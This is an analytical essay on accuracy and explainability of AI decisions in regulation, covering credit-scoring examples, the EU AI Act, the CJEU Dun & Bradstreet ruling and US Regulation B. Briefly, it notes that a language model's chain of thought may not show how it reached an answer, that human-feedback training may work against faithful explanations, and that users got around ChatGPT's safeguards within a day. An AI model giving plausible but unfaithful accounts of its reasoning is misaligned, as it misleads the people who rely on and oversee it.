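# Accuracy and Explainability of AI Decisions as Regulatory Goals: What Can Be Guaranteed and What Can Only Be Improved

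## What accuracy, explanation and guarantee mean for an AI decision

A bank trains a computer model on the records of past borrowers and uses it to decide who gets a loan. An applicant the bank refuses can ask whether the decision was right, meaning that she would have failed to repay, and why the bank made it. Accuracy is about whether a system's decisions are right, and explainability is about whether anyone can give the reasons for them. People who write rules for AI tend to want both. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for both accuracy and explainability for the systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring.

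An AI system can have either accuracy or explainability without the other. A lender that refused everyone born on a Tuesday could fully explain each refusal, and *Beyond Explainability* (2025) warns that people may come to trust a system like this that is easy to explain but unreliable. An opaque model might still be right more often than any loan officer.

The case for making both properties a goal of regulation rests on a claim with three parts:

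1. If AI decisions were accurate and explainable, much of the risk from AI would go away.
2. Both properties are attainable.
3. What stands in the way is mainly cost.

The first part is supported by the idea that reasons expose mistakes. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants in the US National Science Foundation workshop considered a model unsafe if it gave a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. The other two parts are supported by *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, concluded that the explanations the law demands of people should generally be technically feasible for AI systems too, though sometimes onerous in practice. In *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority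 (FCA), staff of the FCA and the Bank of England asked whether lenders could use powerful models and still explain their decisions, and answered "yes, but at a price". *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) reports that the UK's data protection regulator found cost and resources to be the main reason firms gave for not explaining AI decisions.

Not everyone agrees that money is the obstacle to explaining AI decisions. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Time that the US Congress should require explainable systems and leave the method to innovation. According to the same article, developers have no reliable way to explain the decisions of complex systems such as large language models. If the article is right, a firm could spend any amount and still be unable to explain its system's decisions.

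### Accuracy

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a loan and 500 of them would default. A bank that approves everyone decides correctly in 9,500 cases, so its accuracy, in the simple sense of the share of decisions that are correct, is 95%. Now suppose that the bank uses a model and refuses the 1,350 applicants the model marks as likely defaulters. Of these, 400 would have defaulted and 950 would have paid. The bank is right about those 400 and about the 8,550 good payers it accepts, so 8,950 of its decisions are correct and its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than without the model.

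Most lenders would prefer using the model to approving everyone. If the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default, it makes $5.5 million by approving everyone and $7.75 million by using the model. The model avoids 400 bad loans but rejects 950 applicants who would have repaid, and who may well disagree with the lender's preference. Using it is more profitable whenever a default costs more than about 2.4 times what a good loan earns.

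Statisticians call those 950 cases false positives because the model predicted defaults that would not have happened. The 100 defaulters whom the bank accepted are false negatives. The bank can reduce one kind of error by moving the score at which it refuses applicants, but this increases the other kind. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly refused applicants are acceptable to avoid one default, and more data cannot settle that because it is a judgement about whose losses count.

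A figure for accuracy also belongs to a particular population. Imagine a recession in which 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants would default, while the model still picks out 80% of defaulters and still wrongly marks 10% of good payers. The bank now refuses 1,700 people and is right about 800 of them, or 47%. In the better year it was right about only 30% of its refusals. Nothing in the model has changed. Researchers speak of distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from the cases on which its developers tested it, and a recession is an ordinary example. (A real bank has a further difficulty: it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot simply count its false positives.)

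Many models give a probability instead of a verdict. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% turn out as stated. In the original example, about 30% of the refused applicants would default (400 of 1,350), as would just over 1% of the accepted ones (100 of 8,650). A model that gave each group its own figure would be well calibrated. So would a model that gave all 10,000 applicants the same 5%, which is correct on average but useless for choosing between them. Calibration lets the bank rely on the stated probabilities, but it does not ensure that they separate good payers from bad.

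### Explanation

In ordinary speech, almost any clarifying information can pass for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean an account a person can follow of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. The account should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the result. The refused applicant might want to know the main factors in her case, whether a higher income would have changed the outcome, or why the bank lent to a neighbour with similar finances.

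All of these concern a single decision. An explanation can also describe how the model treats applicants in general. Payment history may matter most across all applicants, for example, even if one particular refusal was based mainly on income. The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. The FCA article supposes that even a sophisticated borrower would prefer a short summary of the main factors in her own case, whereas the manager responsible for the model needs to understand far more of it.

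The bank can explain a decision in two main ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a short scoring table or a small decision tree. Or it can use a model that nobody can read and compute an explanation afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. The FCA article takes the post-hoc route with a rich set of mortgage data. It predicts arrears with a large collection of decision trees, which is more accurate than a simple tree but much harder to read. It then uses another algorithm to estimate which factors drove each prediction, and a simplified second model to visualise the results. The complex model still makes the predictions. According to the article, the interpretable route gives up some accuracy, while the post-hoc route takes extra work and may produce only an indicative explanation.

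One common explanation method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's file, collects the model's score for each copy and fits a linear formula to the scores. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They show how many points the score changes with each missed payment or each thousand dollars of income, for applicants similar to this one.

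SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 5% and this applicant's is 30%. Filling in only her income raises the prediction from 5% to 15%, and filling in only her payment history raises it to 12%. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders of filling them in, which attributes 14 points of the 25-point gap to income and 11 to payment history.

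A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the file that would have reversed the decision, such as an income $4,000 higher. There is often more than one such change, so two correct explanations of the same refusal can differ.

A language model can give its own account of a decision in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. This text may not show how the model reached that answer, although readers will naturally assume it does.

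Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computation. Researchers try to find the components that carry information such as an applicant's age, and then alter those components to see whether the decision changes.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what anyone can learn about a complex model from several popular post-hoc methods. It treats mechanistic interpretability as a field separate from both interpretable models and post-hoc methods.

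### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank's letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason for refusal when the model in fact relied on the applicant's postcode. The letter is false as a report of what happened, though the reason is plausible and may even be a good one if her income really was too low for the loan. If she finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address, the bank may refuse her again. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a sound argument for an answer need not describe how the model arrived at it.

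*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Most later work uses this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. That seems right, since a judge with no explanation at least knows that one is missing.

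People's approval of an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their own performance would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) similarly calls for researchers to intervene on the system and observe what changes, instead of relying on subjective assessment.

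Researchers cannot directly observe the process inside a model, so they measure the faithfulness of its explanations through proxies that rest on differing assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) says that the tests available when it appeared measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they look only at outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training language models on human feedback could work against faithful explanations.

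Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation method for complex models. An explanation shorter than the process it describes leaves something out, so the two will differ for some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. They also warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be checked. This is easy for a six-line scoring table, because anyone can add up the points, but it quickly gets harder as the model grows.

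### Four grades of assurance

Evidence that a model is accurate or that an explanation is faithful can be, from strongest to weakest, a proof for every input, a probability bound under stated assumptions, an estimate from testing, or documentation of a good process. Only a proof or a probability bound is a guarantee.

A proof that covers every input rules out exceptions within its terms. If the bank scores applicants by adding up points, and more income always means more points, then a rise in income alone can never turn an approval into a refusal, and no testing is needed to confirm this. But the proof applies only to the property as formally stated, and Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, stresses that a sound check of a formal specification does not show that the specification captures what people wanted. The proof also does not establish that the model is accurate, because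 it covers only the relation between the model's inputs and outputs, and whether a borrower will repay is a fact about the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that proofs about outcomes also need a mathematical model of the world, which can be wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that the available techniques could not yet support strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable general-purpose systems.

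A probability bound allows some error but limits how much. Suppose that auditors draw n past decisions at random, check each against the bank's written lending rules and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after 300 checks with no mistakes the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This conclusion holds only if the checks are independent, the sample comes from the same population as the decisions to which the bank applies the result, and the model has not changed.

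Without those assumptions, the same 300 checks yield only a test estimate, which records how the system did on the cases somebody tried. The 89.5% in the loan example is also a test estimate once the bank applies it to next year's applicants. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. One might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that inference could fail once other motorists get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain, least of all when somebody is looking for them.

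The weakest grade, documented good process, is direct evidence about the people involved but only indirect evidence about the system. For example, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which recommended that banks record their design choices, data sources and assumptions, validate their models, and give independent teams enough influence to challenge them. A bank that did all this would probably catch many errors, but its model could still be bad.

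Other rankings do not all rank the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verification methods from 0 to 10, with various kinds of testing at the lower levels, and hold that only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) says the field has no agreed hierarchy of evidence and proposes one. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grade how much access auditors have and how confident they can be in their conclusions, not what anyone has proved.

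Tan objects to using a single scale because a deterministic check, a statistical bound and an expert's judgement are different kinds of assurance. Tan's test case, the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, needed more than one kind. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks, but the stress criteria went to an engineer because the evidence did not settle them. This is a good objection to reading the grades as a ranking of systems. The grades rank how firmly the evidence supports one stated property, and a proof of something trivial may be less useful to an applicant than a decent test of something she cares about. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call theoretical guarantees the gold standard where the problem and solution can be fully formalised, but say that in most cases they cannot be.

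The same grades apply to explanations. The points listed in a scoring table are the calculation itself, so they explain the score faithfully for every applicant. To test a post-hoc explanation, Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose slightly changing inputs, such as an applicant's income or race, and counting how often the explanation still predicts the model's output. The count is a test estimate, and it becomes a probability bound only if the altered cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. If a bank only has a trained officer review each refusal letter, it has a documented process, but the letters may all be plausible without being faithful to the model.

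## Legal texts and rulings: what regulators ask for

Few rules on AI decisions require a guarantee of accuracy or explainability. For accuracy, lawmakers mostly ask for an adequate level and leave firms to show through tests and documents that they have reached it. They are stricter about the reasons a firm gives to an individual. Both EU and US law require an account of what the decision-maker actually did, so in effect the account must be faithful, but neither specifies how to check this.

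### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on providers, the firms that develop a system and place it on the market, and fewer on deployers, the organisations that use it. Its accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or hiring. Others are products, or safety parts of products, that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, as some medical devices do. Article 15 requires providers to design all of these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

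The Act gives no figure for accuracy, and according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the word in Article 15 does not mean the share of correct outputs. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. Providers must list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Most providers may assess their own compliance, but some systems need an outside assessor. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million.

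Article 15 therefore calls for a test estimate, supported by documentation of how the provider arrived at it, rather than a probability bound. It also calls for consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, which no test before sale can guarantee. For example, such a test cannot establish how a credit model will perform in a recession two years later. The provider can only monitor the system and repair it.

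Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave providers and, later, enforcement agencies to decide how much error is acceptable. They also found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks for measuring accuracy that Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage.

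The EU postponed the requirements partly because standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved Articles 13 and 15 and the other high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 (from 2 August 2026) for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. For products, the Commission may limit parts of these requirements where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

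The same regulation contains an exemption that may matter more than the delay. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A lender could therefore buy a scoring model first sold in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 15 applying to it. Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, but the amended provision does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining would bring a model under the Act.

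### Four choices behind "appropriate"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system accurate enough has made four choices, openly or not: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs of moles.

The choice of metric comes first because accuracy, the obvious one, can mislead. They cite a melanoma app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program calling every mole harmless could score about as well. The provider could instead report recall, the share of melanomas the system finds, or precision, the share of flagged moles that are melanomas. Higher recall means fewer missed cancers, and higher precision means fewer needless appointments and less worry. The provider could also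 increase the penalty for a missed cancer, but this assumes there is a correct way to weigh a patient's death against a clinic's time.

Providers often merge several metrics into one number, which can hide the trade-off between them. The bank's model in the loan example refuses 1,350 applicants and catches 400 of the 500 defaulters, so its recall is 80% and its precision about 30%. A common combined measure, the F1 score, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and for this model it is 0.43. A second model that refuses only 185 applicants, 148 of whom would have defaulted, has a recall of about 30% and a precision of 80%, so its F1 score is also 0.43. The first model turns away 950 people who would have repaid, and the second turns away 37. But the second accepts 352 defaulters, while the first accepts 100. These differences would matter a lot to the bank and its applicants,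 but the F1 score doesn't show them. The Act requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people, but it does not explicitly require separate figures for each kind of error.

The third choice is how to select the test data. If a system finds 19 of the 20 melanomas in a test set, its measured recall is 95%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. For a smaller group, such as Black women, the test set may contain one melanoma or none. Developers try to match the test set to the proportions of the population, but doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once takes a very large dataset. They also have to decide whether photographs of the same patient may be split between the training data and the test data. If they are, the test result may be a poor measure of how well the system will do on new patients.

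To set the threshold, a provider might compare the system with an average dermatologist or with the best one. If a hospital wants to replace yearly check-ups by specialists, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require the system to outperform dermatologists, whereas a system that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower performance. The provider also has to decide how to account for uncertainty in the performance estimate. If the required recall is 90%, the system above meets the requirement when judged by its estimate of 95%, but not when judged by the lower end of its interval.

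Money helps mainly with the third choice, because a provider can pay for more labelled cases and so narrow the interval. The other three are largely judgements about how much harm is tolerable and to whom, which no amount of testing would settle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept the open wording for this reason. They think high-risk uses differ too much for uniform metrics or thresholds to work, and they want providers to document their choices so that others can challenge them. This seems reasonable, but EU guidance on product law says that such requirements should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without standards, and "appropriate" is hardly that precise. Two firms could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it may be sold, yet both meet the documentation requirements.

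### Explanation under the EU AI Act

The Act deals with explanation in two places, for two different readers. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) summarises Article 13, which is for deployers, as a duty to supply instructions that explain a system's capabilities and limitations and enable users to interpret its outputs. In the loan example, these instructions go to the bank, not the applicant. They must describe how the system explains individual outputs only if it has a way to do so, so a provider can comply by supplying a clear manual for a model that nobody can interpret. Article 13 requires documented process, apart from the accuracy figures in the manual, which are test estimates.

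Staff need to understand a manual to follow it, and the Act originally required firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the 2026 amendments, firms need only take measures to support AI literacy and are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level.

Article 86 gives rights to people affected by decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that the model's score decided the matter and that the main elements were income and payment history. That answer would hardly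 be meaningful if the score did not really depend on those two things, but the article contains no test for detecting a false answer. It therefore again provides assurance only of a documented process.

Article 86 formally still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The 2026 regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is outside that chapter and is not among the amended articles. However, the right it grants depends on there being a high-risk system, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of the right follows the high-risk timetable, which means 2 December 2027. That is probably the better reading, although an applicant refused today could try arguing that a system is "listed in Annex III" whether or not Article 6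 applies yet. The exemption for older systems would also seem to affect such an applicant, since its wording covers the whole Act and applies to deployers as well as providers.

Borrowers may not need Article 86, which applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does provide it for credit scoring. Under Article 18(8) of that directive, whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance for the decision. Górski points out that "logic" could still mean anything from a list of the data used to a set of equations.

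### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose the logic involved, and the firm challenged the order in court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The firm had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the court found this too little for her to understand how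 the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused, saying the firm had already disclosed enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to disclose to her.

The expert's list consisted of the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The firm was also to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual profiling had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

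The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges answered that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. A firm must explain its processing even when it is complex. The Court thought that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the firm's actual profiling differed from what it had told CK, the firm would have to explain the difference as well.

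A firm also cannot refuse access simply because it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, but the judges held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the Vienna court still had to decide CK's case.

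The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, but a customer cannot check this from a short letter in plain language. With the expert's full list, CK or someone helping her could have recalculated the score and established whether the explanation was true in her case. Górski reports that courts in several EU countries had concluded that the GDPR does not entitle people to enough detail to recalculate their scores. An authority or a court may be able to do it for them, but most refused customers will never take their case to one and will have to trust the letter.

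The ruling also affects which models firms can use. Günther, Szabados and colleagues proved in 2025 that several popular explanation methods may carry no information about a sufficiently complex model. The Court gives no exemption to a firm that cannot explain its model faithfully, so the firm would have to use a simpler model or stop making fully automated decisions. The GDPR right covers decisions taken solely by automated means, but in the SCHUFA case of December 2023 the Court held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply when an employee reviews the score before the lender refuses credit.

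Telling people what change would have reversed a decision can mislead them, because the advice may no longer hold when they apply again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a refused loan. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as $14,000, and that the advice still holds when she is two years older and her income has changed. These assumptions may be right if the bank uses a simple model. If it uses a complex one, advice that was correct for her first application can be wrong for her next, and she has no way to know which kind of model the bank uses.

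### Specific reasons in US credit law

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals to applicants for decades, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give refused applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The lender may not just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

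The commentary also describes how to find the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant received 20 points for income, 10 for time in her job and 50 for payment history, and those who just passed averaged 45, 25 and 55. She fell short of those averages by 25 points on income, 15 on time in her job and 5 on payment history, so the lender would name income first and time in her job second. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

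This duty is narrower and easier to check than the one in the Court of Justice's ruling. The lender has to name the factors but need not say how or why they counted against the applicant. It may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short, and it need not say what would have changed the outcome. The law does not require the refusal to be right, either. A lender may turn away someone who would have repaid, so long as it does not discriminate unlawfully and its stated reasons are true.

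With a scorecard, the lender can calculate these reasons exactly. A lender that uses a large collection of decision trees has to rely on a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and can at best estimate from tests how often the method identifies the right factors. Regulation B does not specify how often the reasons may be wrong.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders might be unable to validate the approximation when the model is hard to interpret. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders no longer have that official interpretation of the law, but the statute and Regulation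 B still require specific reasons, and neither contains an exception for complex models.

Canada's federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued a guideline on model risk, E-23, that covers both AI and older kinds of models. From 1 May 2027, institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and match the depth of review and monitoring to that rating. Much like the 2011 US guidance on model risk, E-23 calls for a documented process. It does not require institutions to send refused applicants a letter explaining the decision.

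### Explanation or justification

Górski objects that firms meet all these rights to explanation with the output of technical methods such as LIME and SHAP, which developers built for their own use, to find bugs and improve models. A consumer who learns that her age contributed 40% towards a rejection does not know whether the bank was allowed to use her age or what to do next. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without substantive effect. He cites experiments, some of them his own, in which lawyers read passages in which the words that had most influenced a model were marked, and were unsure how to interpret them. Tax lawyers also found technical explanations quite unlike the material they normally work with.

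Górski's alternative is what he calls justifiable AI. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion from the reasons that support it, and Górski applies this distinction to courts. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of what happened in the judge's brain. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply say that the score decided the application. The bank should set out the facts of the applicant's case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the reasoning that leads from these to the refusal. He thinks the existing right to explanation, read broadly, already requires this.

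Górski is right that an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs reasons she can dispute, and that a table of weights gives her little to dispute. But a justification can be plausible without being faithful, like the letter that cited income when the model had relied on the postcode. A better-written letter would make the real reason harder to discover. The comparison with judges is less helpful here than it seems, because a higher court can examine a judge's reasons on their merits and replace the decision, whereas the bank's model will go on using the postcode for the next applicant whatever the letter says. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but concedes that they are prone to hallucination, which he hopes to limit with a layer of logical rules.

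A better remedy for confusing explanations may be to require the firm to state what its explanations do and do not show. Günther and colleagues propose doing this with explanation cards. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings. The advice on the card is to save 100 Deutschmarks, and it holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The firm has to derive these statements mathematically from the model, by finding a range of values within which the model approves every possible file. Within that range the advice is a strict guarantee, which is more than any of the laws above require. If the model is so erratic that the range is tiny, the card will show that too.

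The guarantee covers only the model the bank has today, and the bank may have replaced it by the time the applicant returns with her savings. She also can't tell from the card whether it is reasonable to refuse someone credit for opening a checking account. She would need the kind of justification Górski wants to judge that. But she could only have asked for one after learning that the checking account mattered, and Górski plans to generate justifications by giving the language model the output of technical explanation methods. If that output is wrong, the justification will be for a decision the bank's model did not make.

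## Arguments and case reports: how much risk accuracy and explanation would remove

Laws that ask for accurate and explained decisions rest on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. AI decisions do harm mainly when they are wrong.
2. A more accurate system makes fewer wrong decisions.
3. Explanations expose many of the errors that remain.
4. People can then challenge those errors, and organisations can find out who has to correct them.

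If all four steps hold, a system with both properties should do little harm.

The third step is weaker than it looks. In the loan example, the bank's model refuses 950 people who would have repaid. Suppose 100 of them have a mistake in their files, such as somebody else's missed payment. A letter that gives missed payments as the reason lets them correct the record and get their loans. The other 850 have accurate files but resemble people who default. A faithful explanation tells them why the bank refused them but gives them nothing to correct. The bank's reasons are sound on average, but it is wrong about all 850, and only a more accurate model could help them.

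*Beyond Explainability* puts accuracy ahead of explainability when a system can't have both. It sorts systems by whether they are explainable and whether they are validated, meaning that someone has shown their outputs to be reliable. Opaque systems that fail validation are the most dangerous, because nobody can diagnose their errors, and some may deserve a ban. Explainable systems that developers have not yet fully validated are suitable for trials but not for high-stakes use. Validated but opaque systems can be acceptable even in medicine or finance if explaining them would cost too much, though developers should still invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable.

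### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers go further and argue that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews their arguments before answering them. Alex John London argued in 2019 that only accuracy should matter when doctors choose a diagnostic system. He reasoned that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work, and that a less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests.

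The history of medicine gives London some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but by then many women had undergone a more drastic operation than they needed.

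Krishnan (2020) considers three reasons for demanding explanations and rejects each. Doctors may want an explanation to justify relying on a system, but she thinks its reliability already justifies that. Regulators may want one to detect discrimination, but they can compare outcomes between groups without looking inside the model. A doctor who disagrees with the system may want help reconciling the two opinions, but Krishnan thinks knowing which features the system considered is enough. Buijsman doubts this last claim, because experiments have found that showing people the most influential features does little to improve their decisions. Krishnan's answer on discrimination is better, but it helps regulators more than individuals. Refusal rates may show that a lender disadvantages an ethnic group, but an applicant can't tell from them whether the lender refused her because of her ethnicity.

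Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process that produced it is reliable. By reliability they mean more than a good test score. Buijsman interprets their standard as ruling out a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces, however well it scores, because experts know that faces do not indicate criminality.

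Durán and Jongsma also doubt that post-hoc explanations solve the problem. If a doctor uses a second algorithm to explain the first, she needs a reason to trust the second. The second algorithm may produce an attractive heat map while ignoring variables that mattered, and she can't inspect its workings either. This is a good reason not to trust an untested heat map, but auditors can test an explanation method on altered inputs, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose. If testing can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic algorithm, it can probably justify trust in an opaque explanatory one too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a system well enough to use it better and to justify their decisions.

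Durán and Jongsma call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying what a doctor does. She may be right to believe the algorithm's diagnosis of cancer and still have to work out with the patient whether chemotherapy is a good idea.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that belief and action are hard to separate in medicine. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and the patient can't disagree with that judgement if nobody can see it.

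Véliz and colleagues also point out that an algorithm's reliability can fade. An algorithm might correctly rate doubtful tumours as more serious in patients from a certain postcode because a toxic factory there causes aggressive cancers. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on sending people from that postcode to surgery they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, since a patient who has lost a harmless tumour looks much like one whom surgery has cured. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. An explanation might reveal it more cheaply, at least if it included the postcode and the doctor reading it had heard about the factory.

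### Reasons as something people are owed

Other philosophers think that people are owed reasons whether or not those reasons improve outcomes. According to Buijsman, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. On this view, people need to know the rules to plan their lives around them, present their own case and hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. Vaassen (2022) argues that people can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't understand the decisions that constrain them. Lazar (2024) is more concerned with the power that AI gives its operators over others. He thinks this power is legitimate only if they explain how they use it, even when they use it for the common good.

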